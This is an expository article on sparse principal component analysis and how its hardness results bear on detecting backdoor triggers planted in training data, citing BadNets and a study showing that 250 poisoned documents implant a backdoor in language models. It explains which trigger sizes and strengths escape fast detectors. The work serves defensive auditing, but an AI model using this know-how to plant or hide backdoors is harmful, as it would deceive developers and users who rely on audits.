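# Sparse-PCA hardness and the detection of backdoor triggers confined to few coordinates

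## Backdoor triggers and the problem of detecting a sparse spike

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular change, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Many triggers alter only a few pixels of an image or a few words of a text. If enough training samples carry such a trigger, the affected entries vary more than they otherwise would, and they vary together.

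Statisticians call the problem of finding patterns of this kind sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Some of these patterns are strong enough for an exhaustive search to detect, but no known fast algorithm can detect them. Whether real triggers can be among these patterns matters to anyone who audits models or training data.

### How a trigger gets into a model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" for attacks on a model during its training. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training samples, and the model learns to associate it with the output the attacker wants.

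The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the poisoned images carried a wrong label. On clean images, the resulting network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained one, and sometimes slightly below it, so a user who tested the network only on clean images would have accepted it. With the bright pixel present, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit more than 99.9% of the time. *BadNets* also describes a traffic-sign detector that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the sign had a yellow square the size of a sticky note on it.

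In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The backdoored models wrote gibberish after a trigger phrase and ordinary text otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). So the poison fraction, the share of samples that carry the trigger, can be extremely small and can shrink as the training set grows.

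The theory of sparse patterns applies when a trigger changes only k of the d coordinates in each sample. A coordinate is one entry of the data vector, such as a pixel's brightness, an indicator for whether a token occurs, or a feature that a network has computed. The one-pixel trigger has d = 784 and k = 1. NIST also describes triggers that spread over a whole image or change with the input, and the theory is little help against those.

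### Variance, tests and running time

Suppose we have n samples, each a vector with d coordinates. The variance of a coordinate measures how widely it scatters around its mean, and the covariance of two coordinates measures how much they vary together. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The projections of the samples onto a unit vector u have variance uᵀΣu, and ordinary PCA finds the direction u that makes this variance largest. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a k-sparse direction, meaning one with at most k nonzero entries, that has unusually large variance.

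An auditor checking a data set for a trigger tests the null hypothesis that the data are clean against the alternative that some samples carry a trigger. The test can raise a false alarm (a type I error) or miss a trigger (a type II error). A test that always answers "clean" never raises a false alarm but misses every trigger, so its two error probabilities add up to 1, as do those of a coin toss. In the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, Wein (2025) defines strong detection as the case where the sum of the two error probabilities tends to 0 as the problem grows, and weak detection as the case where it stays below 1 by a fixed margin.

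Let P and Q be the distributions of the whole data set of n samples under the two hypotheses. The best possible test has errors that sum to exactly 1 − TV(P, Q), where the total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If this distance is close to 0, no test works, however long it runs. The auditor does not know which coordinates the trigger touches, so the alternative is a large family of distributions. The usual approach is to draw the k coordinates at random, which turns the family into a single Q. If even this averaged problem is impossible, then so is catching every trigger in the family.

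Total variation distance does not account for running time. In this theory, an algorithm is "fast" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. Trying every set of k coordinates is not fast in this sense once k grows with d. Even for the small digit images, there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 10 pixels out of 784.

### From a trigger to a spike

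The simplest model of clean data takes each sample from N(0, I), the Gaussian distribution in which all d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Every direction then has variance exactly 1. Now suppose that each sample independently receives the trigger with probability ε, and that the trigger shifts each of k coordinates by an amount a, up or down, in the same way every time. Let v be the vector with entries ±1/√k on the touched coordinates and 0 elsewhere, so that v has length 1 and the whole shift is a√k·v. A sample is then

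x = z + b·a√k·v,

where z is a clean sample and b equals 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Because z and b are independent, their contributions to the covariance add. The clean part contributes I. The other part is a fixed vector multiplied by b, and b has variance ε − ε² = ε(1−ε). Therefore

Cov(x) = I + ε(1−ε)ka²·vvᵀ = I + θvvᵀ, with θ = ε(1−ε)ka².

This is a special case of a formula from Verzelen and Arias-Castro (2014), *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models*, for any mixture of two Gaussians with the same covariance and means that differ in only a few coordinates.

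The term θvvᵀ is the sparse spike, and θ is its strength. The variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The extra variance is spread over the touched coordinates, so each one's variance rises by only θ/k, which is ε(1−ε)a². Each pair of touched coordinates has a covariance of the same magnitude, positive or negative.

For example, if 1% of the samples carry a trigger that shifts 10 coordinates by 3 standard deviations, θ is about 0.89. The variance along v nearly doubles, but the variance of each shifted coordinate rises only from 1 to about 1.09. An auditor who knew v could easily detect the trigger, but one who doesn't must either notice an excess of 0.09 in ten of d noisy coordinates or identify the right ten together.

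Doubling the amplitude a quadruples the spike strength θ. When ε is small, θ is close to εka², so if the number of poisoned samples stays fixed as the data set size n grows, θ falls in proportion to 1/n. If the poison fraction that Souly and colleagues report for their largest model is read as a share of samples, the same ten-coordinate trigger would have a θ of about 0.00014.

The amplitude a is measured in standard deviations of the clean data, which excludes some simple triggers. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner of their digit images was always dark in clean data. A pixel that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so no finite a describes a bright trigger pixel there, and an auditor could spot it simply by comparing the data with a few clean images. The model is meant for triggers on coordinates that vary in clean data.

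### What the Gaussian spike model leaves out

Most of the theory takes one more step away from poisoned data. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension*, test

N(0, I) against N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is k-sparse and has length 1.

Under both hypotheses the data are exactly Gaussian with mean zero. Poisoned data have the same covariance as the alternative, but they form two clouds, usually one large and one very small, a distance a√k apart. Poisoning also shifts the mean of the data by εa√k·v, which can be a strong clue by itself. The poisoned samples may also have wrong labels, and in an image the pixels the trigger changes are often adjacent.

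The Gaussian spike model describes the trigger only through the covariance. Its conclusions therefore hold for tests that use only second moments (variances and covariances), or for data that are Gaussian.

This matters more for negative results than for positive ones. *Curse of Heterogeneity* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2018) points out that detecting a sparse mixture is the easier problem, because an algorithm for sparse PCA can also detect the mixture. This holds at least for algorithms that work through the covariance, so one that finds Gaussian spikes of a given strength should also find triggers of the same strength. But even if no fast test can find a Gaussian spike, a fast test may still find a trigger with the same θ through the mean or the labels.

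Fan and colleagues also prove a hardness result for mixtures directly, against algorithms that learn about the data only through estimated averages. But their hard cases have mean zero under both hypotheses, and the mixing proportion stays fixed as the data grow. Verzelen and Arias-Castro also keep the proportion away from 0 and 1. They regard very small proportions as a closely related problem, contamination, and set it aside. Many backdoors are contamination problems, so rates from these papers should be applied to a tiny ε with some care.

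Modelling clean data as N(0, I) also assumes that the auditor has a clean reference, meaning a description of what clean data look like. If the clean covariance is known, the auditor can rescale the data so that this covariance becomes I, but the spike may no longer be sparse unless the original covariance is diagonal. Without a clean reference the approach fails, because natural data have their own high-variance directions. Verzelen and Arias-Castro note that looking for unusually large eigenvalues (variances along principal directions) becomes meaningless when the covariance is unknown. NIST cites a similar finding that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors in general are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data.

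### What an auditor holds and wants to know

So far we have assumed that the auditor has the training data, like a developer who gathers text from the web and worries that strangers have tampered with it. Others receive only the network's weights, the numbers set by training. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user pays an outside party to train a network or downloads one, and never sees the poisoned samples. The weights may still contain a trace of the trigger. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to do nothing but recognise the trigger.

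NIST's classification divides defences along similar lines, separating methods that clean the training data from methods that reconstruct the trigger or inspect the trained model. A spike can in principle appear in the training data or, if one treats the rows of a weight matrix as samples, in the model, but n, d and the clean reference mean quite different things in the two cases. Evidence about spikes in the data therefore does not automatically carry over to spikes in the weights, or the reverse.

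Auditors also differ in whether they need only detection, which means deciding whether a trigger exists, or recovery, which means finding the coordinates it touches. Recovery is at least as hard, because anyone who can find the right coordinates can then detect the trigger by checking whether the variance there is too large. It can also be strictly harder. Wein gives the example of a random graph with an unusually dense group of vertices hidden in it. In some cases, counting all the edges reveals that the group exists, but finding its members is harder. The theory concentrates on detection partly because, if detection is infeasible, exact recovery is too.

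An auditor may also want to find and delete the poisoned samples, which can be even harder than detecting that the data set is poisoned. Suppose that half the samples carry the trigger and the auditor knows everything about it. According to Verzelen and Arias-Castro, even the best rule then misclassifies a share of samples equal to the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds a√k/2. For a shift of one standard deviation on four coordinates, this is about 16%, however many samples there are. With enough data, it may be clear that a data set is poisoned but not which samples to remove. Detection may be enough for someone deciding whether to train on the data at all.

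### The question

With n, d and k fixed, no test can distinguish the clean and poisoned data sets when the spike strength θ is close to zero. The information limit is the weakest spike that some test can detect, whatever its running time. The efficient threshold is the weakest spike that known polynomial-time tests detect, and it may lie well above the information limit. Spike strengths between the two make up the hard region. Wein labels the three ranges, from weakest to strongest, "impossible", "hard" and "easy".

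Mathematicians can prove where the information limit lies, at least up to constants, but the efficient threshold depends on the best known algorithms, and a better one could lower it. Proving that no such algorithm exists would settle the P versus NP problem, so the evidence for the hard region has to be indirect. Much of it links sparse PCA to other problems for which decades of work have produced no fast algorithm, especially planted clique, the problem of telling a random graph from one with a hidden, fully connected group of vertices.

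Both boundaries describe how θ must scale as n, d and k grow together, so they give only a rough guide for a single data set. The theory also usually assumes that the tester knows k, which an auditor normally would not. This is a smaller problem, since Berthet and Rigollet note that one can run the test for several values of k and correct for the number of attempts.

The formula θ = ε(1−ε)ka² converts a boundary on the spike strength θ into a boundary on the trigger. Increasing the number of touched coordinates k at a fixed amplitude a strengthens the spike, but it also gives the auditor more sets of coordinates to consider, as long as k is well below d. Whether this makes the trigger easier or harder to detect depends on the test. For which values of n, d, k, ε and a can a fast test succeed?

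## What unlimited computation could detect

An auditor with unlimited computing time can try every set of k coordinates that a trigger might touch and check whether the data vary too much along some direction within that set. No test can beat this search by more than a constant factor, so its performance sets the information limit.

### The exhaustive test

For a symmetric matrix A, the k-sparse largest eigenvalue is

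λₖ(A) = the maximum of uᵀAu over all unit vectors u with at most k nonzero entries.

When A is a covariance matrix, this is the largest variance along any direction that uses at most k coordinates. It equals 1 for the clean covariance I and 1 + θ for the spiked covariance I + θvvᵀ. The auditor has only n samples, so the test of Berthet and Rigollet uses the empirical covariance matrix Σ̂, the average of xxᵀ over the samples x:

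1. Compute Σ̂.
2. For each set of k coordinates, take the k-by-k block of Σ̂ that belongs to it and compute the block's largest eigenvalue.
3. Keep the largest of these eigenvalues, which is λₖ(Σ̂).
4. Report a trigger if λₖ(Σ̂) exceeds a threshold somewhat above 1.

For a single set of k coordinates, called a support, the second step is ordinary PCA on those coordinates, which is fast. The full computation is slow only because there are so many supports to check.

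### Why the search succeeds

The test works if λₖ(Σ̂) is reliably large when there is a spike and reliably small when there is none. The first half is easy, because it is enough to look at the true direction v. Each projection vᵀx is Gaussian with variance 1 + θ, so vᵀΣ̂v is 1 + θ times an average of n squared standard Gaussian variables. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no smaller than

1 + θ − 2(1 + θ)√(log(1/δ)/n).

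The maximum λₖ(Σ̂) is at least as large.

The second half is harder because the test takes a maximum over infinitely many directions, and a few of them will have unusually high variance by chance. For one fixed direction, the empirical variance on clean data exceeds 1 by more than 2√(t/n) + 2t/n with probability at most e⁻ᵗ. To extend this bound to all directions, Berthet and Rigollet first reduce the infinite set to a finite one. Within each support, they pick at most 9ᵏ directions, spaced closely enough that the largest excess over all directions is at most twice the largest excess over the chosen ones. There are at most (ed/k)ᵏ supports, where e ≈ 2.718, so (9ed/k)ᵏ directions are enough in total.

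They then apply the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is at most (9ed/k)ᵏe⁻ᵗ, which equals δ if

t = k log(9ed/k) + log(1/δ).

On clean data, λₖ(Σ̂) is therefore at most 1 + 4√(t/n) + 4t/n with probability at least 1 − δ. When n is much larger than t, the square-root term dominates, and sampling noise raises λₖ(Σ̂) above 1 by at most a constant times √(k log(d/k)/n). If the spike is stronger than that, λₖ(Σ̂) falls below the threshold on clean data and above it on poisoned data.

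In full, the theorem guarantees that, for any k-sparse v in the Gaussian spike model, the false-alarm and miss probabilities are both at most δ whenever θ exceeds

4√(t/n) + 4t/n + 4√(log(1/δ)/n),

provided that this expression is at most 1. Take d = 10,000 coordinates, k = 25, n = 100,000 samples and δ = 5%. The guarantee then starts at a θ of about 0.22. If the auditor already knew v, the same calculation for a single direction would give about 0.02, so not knowing where the trigger is raises the bar roughly tenfold.

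### From Gaussian spikes to poisoned data

Poisoned data are not Gaussian, but the argument uses the Gaussian assumption only to keep empirical variances close to true ones. In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet (2013) drop the assumption and require this closeness directly. For every ν, the empirical variance of clean data along any fixed direction must be within 4√(log(1/ν)/n) + 4log(1/ν)/n of 1 with probability at least 1 − ν. With a spike, the empirical variance along v must not fall too far below 1 + θ.

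Under these conditions, the threshold is 1 + 8s, where s = √(k log(6ed/(kδ))/n). Both error probabilities are then at most δ for every θ between 15s and 1. The theorem also assumes that δ is below 1/3, that k is at most d^0.49 and that n is large enough. In the running example, the guarantee starts at about θ = 0.81 instead of 0.22, because the more general result has considerably larger constants.

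Replacing the Gaussian spike with the triggers described earlier doesn't change the analysis of clean data, and detecting poisoned data still requires only a large variance along v. That variance depends on how many samples carry the trigger. If 250 are expected, the actual number typically differs by about 6%, and the extra variance changes by a similar proportion. The exhaustive test should therefore detect triggers about as well as it detects Gaussian spikes, unless only a handful of samples are poisoned.

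According to the first of the two papers, its bounds also hold when the clean covariance is not exactly I, as long as the clean distribution is Gaussian and no k-sparse direction has variance above 1. Even mild correlations can break this condition. If 25 coordinates each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the variance along the direction that weights them equally is 1.24. That excess of 0.24 is larger than the 0.22 at which the guarantee starts in the example. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually correlated far more strongly than 0.01.

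An auditor who doesn't know k loses little by running the test for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With 10,000 coordinates, this takes 14 tests, the last at k = 8,192. Correcting for 14 tests adds only log 14, about 2.6, to t, which is already above 230 in the example. If the trigger's size falls between two values of k, the test at the larger value still covers it, with a threshold at most about √2 times the threshold for the exact size. *Minimax rates in variance and covariance changepoint testing* (2024) uses a similar grid of sparsities to detect a change in covariance partway through a sequence of data, and also estimates the noise level from the data.

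### Why no test can do much better

As before, let P be the distribution of the whole data set without a spike, and let Q be the distribution with a spike, averaged over a random choice of the k-sparse direction v. The likelihood ratio L is the density of the data under Q divided by its density under P. Its average under P is always 1. If L is close to 1 for nearly all clean data sets, the data contain almost no evidence about whether a spike is present. The variance of L under P is E_P[L²] − 1, so the second moment E_P[L²] measures how much L differs from 1.

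The second moment has an exact formula. For a fixed v, the likelihood ratio of a single sample x is

(1 + θ)^(−1/2) · exp(θ(vᵀx)² / (2(1 + θ))).

Since Q averages over v, L is an average over v too, and L² is an average over two independent draws, v and v′. Multiplying the ratio for v by the ratio for v′ and averaging over clean samples x gives (1 − θ²⟨v,v′⟩²)^(−1/2), where ⟨v,v′⟩ is the inner product, or overlap, of the two directions. The n samples are independent, so their factors multiply:

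E_P[L²] = E[(1 − θ²⟨v,v′⟩²)^(−n/2)], for θ < 1.

*Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof that works for any way of drawing v. The right-hand side depends only on how much two random sparse directions overlap, not on the data.

If this quantity stays below some constant M as the problem grows, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any test with false-alarm probability α detects the spike with probability at most √(Mα). The detection probability therefore tends to 0 whenever α does, so the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection cannot both tend to 0. This rules out strong detection by any test, whatever its running time.

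A bounded second moment does not rule out weak detection. Perry and colleagues point out that thresholding the total variance can beat guessing in the models they study. They also bound the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections at any finite sample size. Their inequality implies that the detection probability is at most α + √((M − 1)α(1 − α)), where α is the false-alarm rate and M is the second moment. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects at most 27% of spikes if M is 2, and at most 12% if M is 1.1.

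Whether the second moment is bounded depends on how much two random supports overlap. With d = 10,000 and k = 25, they have no coordinate in common about 94% of the time, and the term inside the average is then exactly 1. Large values come from the rare draws in which the supports overlap heavily. The two draws choose the same support with probability 1/(d choose k), and the term is then at most about exp(nθ²/2) when θ is small. This contribution is negligible as long as nθ²/2 is well below log(d choose k), which is roughly k log(d/k). The number of supports therefore determines both how far chance can raise the exhaustive test's statistic and how weak a spike must be to escape every test.

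Partial coincidences need a separate argument. Berthet and Rigollet take all nonzero entries of v equal to 1/√k, so that two supports sharing R coordinates have overlap R/k. If θ is at most 1/√2, the term inside the average is at most exp(nθ²R/k). Each of the k coordinates in one support belongs to the other with probability k/d, and the dependence between these events works in the proof's favour. The average is therefore at most

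(1 + (k/d)(exp(nθ²/k) − 1))ᵏ.

Setting θ² = k log(1 + cd/k²)/n turns this into (1 + c/k)ᵏ, which is at most eᶜ for all n, d and k.

By the impossibility theorem, for every ν > 0 there is a constant c such that, if θ is below both √(k log(1 + cd/k²)/n) and 1/√2, every test has either a false-alarm probability or a worst-case miss probability of at least 1/2 − ν. The proof works with c = log(1 + 8ν²). For ν = 0.1 and the running example, the bound is about 0.014, and below it one of those two error probabilities is at least 40%. The guarantee for the exhaustive test starts at 0.22, about 16 times higher. The theorems agree on how the limit scales, but they don't settle whether detection is possible between these two values.

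### Larger triggers and the signs of their shifts

The upper and lower bounds agree only when k is well below √d. The upper bound contains log(d/k), and the lower bound contains log(1 + cd/k²). These logarithms are of the same order if d is at least k^(2+η) for some fixed η > 0, but for larger k the lower bound's logarithm shrinks quickly.

Cai, Ma and Wu closed this gap in *Optimal Estimation and Rank Detection for Sparse Spiked Covariance Matrices* (2013) by giving the nonzero entries of v random signs. The products in ⟨v,v′⟩ then partly cancel, which keeps the second moment smaller. They proved that, for every k from 1 to d, reliable detection is impossible when θ is below a small constant times √(k log(ed/k)/n). The exhaustive search matches this rate when the rate is small.

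A trigger that only brightens pixels is easier to detect than one that brightens some and darkens others, but only if it touches hundreds of them. If a trigger shifts every coordinate it touches upwards, an auditor can look at the variance of the sum of all d coordinates. The direction of that sum has a squared overlap of k/d with v, so the variance along it rises by θk/d. Sampling noise is about 1/√n, so the rise is detectable once θ is well above d/(k√n). Cai and colleagues found the same expression in the detection limit for directions with only positive entries. This threshold is lower than the general limit when k is larger than about d^(2/3), which is roughly 460 of 10,000 coordinates.

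### Why sparsity helps

Ordinary PCA searches all directions, and when there are many coordinates, noise alone gives some direction a large empirical variance. For clean Gaussian data, the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ is close to (1 + √(d/n))² when d and n are both large. With 10,000 coordinates and 100,000 samples, this is about 1.73, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A spike pushes the largest eigenvalue above this level only if θ exceeds √(d/n), which is about 0.32 here.

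The threshold √(d/n) is also the information limit for a direction that is not sparse. Perry and colleagues show that if v is equally likely to point anywhere, no test can make both error probabilities vanish when θ is below √(d/n). The advantage of the exhaustive test therefore comes from knowing that v is sparse. A general direction has about d free parameters that can be fit to the noise, while a k-sparse direction has only k plus a choice of support, which together replace d in the threshold with a term of order k log(d/k).

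The exhaustive test's advantage grows with the number of coordinates, d. If d rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 while n stays at 100,000 and k at 25, the limit √(d/n) rises tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.2. The guarantee for the exhaustive test rises only from about 0.22 to 0.27, because it depends on d only logarithmically.

Sparsity helps detection only when it is strong enough, though. Banks and colleagues (2016), in *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, studied a related model in which a fixed fraction of v's entries are nonzero and the noise is a random symmetric matrix. In that model, no test beats the PCA threshold when the fraction is relatively large, but the information limit drops strictly below that threshold when the fraction is small enough.

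The exhaustive search also gives the auditor an estimate of the trigger's location, which is the sparse direction with the largest empirical variance. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2016), in *Statistical and Computational Trade-offs in Estimation of Sparse Principal Components*, measured the estimate's error by the sine of its angle with v. They proved that the expected error is at most 7√(k log d/(nθ²)) under concentration conditions similar to those above, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when θ is below a small constant and k is between 7 and √d. With unlimited computation, approximate recovery therefore becomes possible at about the same spike strength as detection.

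### The cost of the search

With d = 10,000 and k = 25, there are about 6 × 10⁷⁴ possible supports. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 2 × 10⁴⁹ years to check them all.

The search is practical for very small triggers. There are about 1.7 × 10¹¹ sets of three coordinates out of 10,000, and checking them all at a billion sets per second takes under three minutes. For any fixed k, the number of sets grows as dᵏ, so the test runs in polynomial time.

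Some algorithms can find optimal or near-optimal supports without checking every one. *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA* (2026) uses branch and bound, which divides the supports into groups and calculates an upper limit on the variance that each group could contain. If that limit is below the best variance found so far, the algorithm discards the group without checking its supports individually. *Solving Large-Scale Sparse PCA to Certifiable (Near) Optimality* (Bertsimas, Cory-Wright and Pauphilet, 2020) found provably optimal sets of 5 variables out of 300. For thousands of variables, a looser method came within 1–2% of a proven upper limit within hours. According to *Sparse PCA: a Geometric Approach* (2022), solvers of this type have reached near-optimal answers with tens of thousands of variables, but only for k up to 10. *Efficient Sparse PCA via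 Block-Diagonalization* (Zhu, 2024) made an exact solver about 100 times faster on average by splitting the covariance matrix into blocks, but this introduced an average error of 0.61%.

These figures may be too optimistic for an auditor. Pruning works well when one set of variables clearly stands out, but a spike near the information limit is only slightly stronger than the best chance patterns, so the solver can rule out few candidates.

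Complexity theory also gives a reason not to expect a fast exact method. Berthet and Rigollet represent a graph as a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and for each pair of connected vertices, and 0s elsewhere. The k-sparse largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λₖ, equals k exactly when the graph contains k vertices that are all connected to one another. Deciding whether such a group exists is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method that computed λₖ for every matrix would prove that P equals NP.

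That argument concerns the worst possible matrix, but an auditor's Σ̂ is random, so a fast test might fail on some contrived matrices and still work on nearly every data set. It also might not need to compute λₖ to tell clean data from poisoned data. In 2013, Cai and colleagues wrote that finding a computationally feasible test with the sensitivity of the exhaustive one was an open problem. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, still lists sparse PCA among the problems where polynomial-time methods appear to need substantially stronger signals.

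## What fast tests detect

Exhaustive search is slow because it examines the touched coordinates jointly, in sets of k. Faster tests examine single coordinates or pairs in the covariance matrix, or search all directions at once without using sparsity. The best known polynomial-time tests detect a spike when θ exceeds roughly the smaller of k√(log d/n) and √(d/n). This value, called the efficient threshold, is about √k times the information limit when k is well below √d.

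### One coordinate at a time

The simplest test, diagonal thresholding, uses only the diagonal of the empirical covariance matrix Σ̂:

1. Compute the empirical variance of each of the d coordinates.
2. Take the largest one.
3. Report a trigger if it exceeds a threshold slightly above 1.

A spike adds θvᵢ² to the variance of coordinate i. The squares vᵢ² add up to 1 over k coordinates, so at least one of them is 1/k or more, and the variance of that coordinate rises by at least θ/k. On clean data, the union bound now has to cover only d coordinates instead of every sparse direction. It shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest empirical variance is at most

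1 + 2√(log(d/δ)/n) + 2log(d/δ)/n.

The test therefore works once θ/k exceeds a constant times √(log d/n), which gives a threshold of about k√(log d/n) for θ.

Johnstone and Lu introduced the method to find v, not just to detect it. They kept the k coordinates with the largest variances and computed the top eigenvector of the corresponding block of Σ̂. According to Deshpande and Montanari's *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2014), when θ and d/n stay fixed, this method finds the right coordinates with high probability if k is below a constant times √(n/log d), and fails if k is above a larger constant times the same quantity.

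For a trigger, the rise θ/k is ε(1−ε)a². When ε is small, the diagonal test therefore needs, up to a constant,

εa² > √(log d/n).

The diagonal test's threshold does not depend on k, the number of touched coordinates, because the test checks each coordinate separately. In the same terms, the information limit is εa² ≈ √(log(d/k)/(kn)), which falls as k grows. A trigger on 100 coordinates is thus easier for exhaustive search to detect than one on 25 coordinates with the same amplitude, but about equally hard for the diagonal test. Triggers with uneven shifts are easier for the diagonal test to detect, since only the most strongly shifted coordinate has to stand out.

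### All directions at once

Ordinary PCA, which uses only the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂, detects a spike once θ exceeds √(d/n). *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) restates what happens on either side of this threshold as d and n grow in a fixed ratio. At or below the threshold, the top eigenvector becomes perpendicular to v, so it contains no information about the trigger's location. Above it, the largest eigenvalue converges to (1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ)). For d = n and θ = 2, this limit is 4.5, compared with 4 for clean data.

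For a trigger, the condition for detection becomes εa² > √(d/n)/k, so each additional coordinate makes the trigger easier for this test to detect. Ignoring constants, this test can detect weaker triggers than the diagonal test once k exceeds √(d/log d), about 33 for d = 10,000.

While k is well below √d, widening a trigger at a fixed amplitude therefore makes it easier to detect by exhaustive search but not by fast tests. Once k passes √d, fast tests also detect wider triggers more easily. The gap between the two kinds of test is widest for triggers that touch around √d coordinates.

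### Pairs of coordinates

A trigger also makes the touched coordinates vary together, and the diagonal test ignores this. Krauthgamer, Nadler and Vilenchik (2013), in *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?*, proposed a method called covariance thresholding that uses the off-diagonal entries as well. In the version that Deshpande and Montanari analysed, the steps are:

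1. Split the samples into two halves and compute Σ̂ − I for each half.
2. In the first matrix, set every entry smaller than τ/√n in magnitude to zero, and move all other entries towards zero by τ/√n. Here τ is a constant, such as 3.
3. Compute the top eigenvector of the result and keep only its large entries.
4. Multiply the second matrix by this vector, and output the coordinates where the product is large.

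For detection alone, it is enough to check whether the thresholded matrix has an unusually large eigenvalue.

Sampling noise gives each off-diagonal entry a standard deviation of about 1/√n, while each pair of touched coordinates has a covariance of magnitude about θ/k. Krauthgamer and colleagues illustrate the idea with θ = 1, k at most √n/10 and a cutoff of 5/√n. A noise entry exceeds this cutoff only if it lies at least five standard deviations from its mean, and a touched pair falls below it only after a deviation of similar size.

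The method also works when much of the noise survives the cutoff. Take d = n = 10,000, k = 25 and θ = 1, so that touched pairs have a covariance of 0.04 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. A cutoff of 0.03 leaves about 27 noise entries in every row, slightly more than the 24 partners of a touched coordinate. But these noise entries are scattered across the matrix with random signs, so they reinforce one another very little, and their largest eigenvalue is about 0.04 if we treat them as independent. The touched pairs all sit in one 25-by-25 block and produce an eigenvalue of about 0.26, even after shrinking.

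*Sparse PCA: Algorithms, Adversarial Perturbations and Certificates* (d'Orsi, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives the threshold for covariance thresholding as roughly (k/√n)√log(d/k²), for k up to about √d/2 and n at least k². This improves on the diagonal test by replacing log d with log(d/k²). The two logarithms differ only by a constant factor if k is a small power of d, but the improvement matters when k is close to √d. For θ = 1 and k = √d/10, ignoring constants, covariance thresholding needs about 4.6k² samples, and the top-eigenvalue test needs 100k². The diagonal test needs k² log d samples, and its log factor keeps growing with d.

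Deshpande and Montanari also checked whether the missing logarithm matters at realistic sizes. They simulated 100 data sets per setting, with d = n between 625 and 5,000. For k up to about 1.1√n, covariance thresholding found a larger share of the right coordinates as d increased. Diagonal thresholding found a smaller share as d increased whenever k was a fixed multiple of √n.

### A convex relaxation

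The semidefinite relaxation starts from the exhaustive test and enlarges the set of candidates until the search becomes easy. The quantity uᵀΣ̂u, which that test maximises over k-sparse unit vectors u, equals the trace of Σ̂Z for the matrix Z = uuᵀ. The relaxation maximises the same trace but allows any Z that

- has no negative eigenvalues,
- has trace 1, and
- has entries whose absolute values add up to at most k.

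Every Z from the exhaustive test satisfies these conditions, because the absolute values of a k-sparse unit vector's entries add up to at most √k. The enlarged set is convex, so semidefinite programming finds the maximum in polynomial time. The test reports a trigger if the maximum exceeds a threshold.

Since the maximum is at least λₖ(Σ̂), a spike raises it at least as reliably as it raises the statistic of the exhaustive test. The disadvantage is that the additional matrices Z can fit more of the noise in clean data. Berthet and Rigollet bound this effect with a duality argument. For any symmetric matrix U, the maximum is no larger than the top eigenvalue of Σ̂ + U plus k times the largest entry of U in magnitude. They choose U to cancel all the off-diagonal noise, which leaves only the diagonal of Σ̂, with a top eigenvalue close to 1. The noise entries are at most of order √(log d/n),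 so the second term adds about k√(log d/n), the same as the threshold of the diagonal test.

With a sharper analysis, d'Orsi and colleagues show that, when n is at least of order d, this one program matches covariance thresholding for small k and the top eigenvalue for large k. It also withstands small adversarial changes to the data that defeat the thresholding methods.

The relaxation's main drawback is speed. In 2013, Berthet and Rigollet considered it too slow for their simulations and instead used a faster statistic derived from the same duality argument. This statistic is the minimum over z of kz plus the top eigenvalue of Σ̂ after its entries are shrunk towards zero by z. It has the same theoretical guarantee as the relaxation. With d = 500, n = 200, k = 30 and θ = 4, it separated clean from spiked data almost perfectly, while the largest diagonal entry had nearly the same distribution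 in both cases.

The two authors then tested whether their statistic could match exhaustive search in practice. They fixed θ at 1, set k to about √d, and varied d from 50 to 500. The miss rate depended on k² log(d/k)/n, and dropped sharply when this ratio fell to around 0.1. If the statistic matched exhaustive search, the miss rate would have depended on k log(d/k)/n instead. So the efficient threshold describes how the test behaves, and isn't only a product of loose proofs.

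More recent work has mostly made such tests faster. According to *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the best general solvers for the relaxation take at least about d^4.5 steps in theory, and the fastest complete implementation takes about d⁴/√n. The paper's method avoids semidefinite programming. It starts from a single coordinate, multiplies by the empirical covariance matrix, keeps the largest entries of the result (on the order of k² of them), and repeats this about log k times on fresh samples. It does this from each of the d coordinates and returns the candidate with the largest empirical variance. A start at one of the touched coordinates already overlaps with v, and each multiplication strengthens the overlap. The method takes about nd² steps and needs on the order of k² log k log d samples when the spike is strong. It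 also works on some correlated data where simple thresholding fails.

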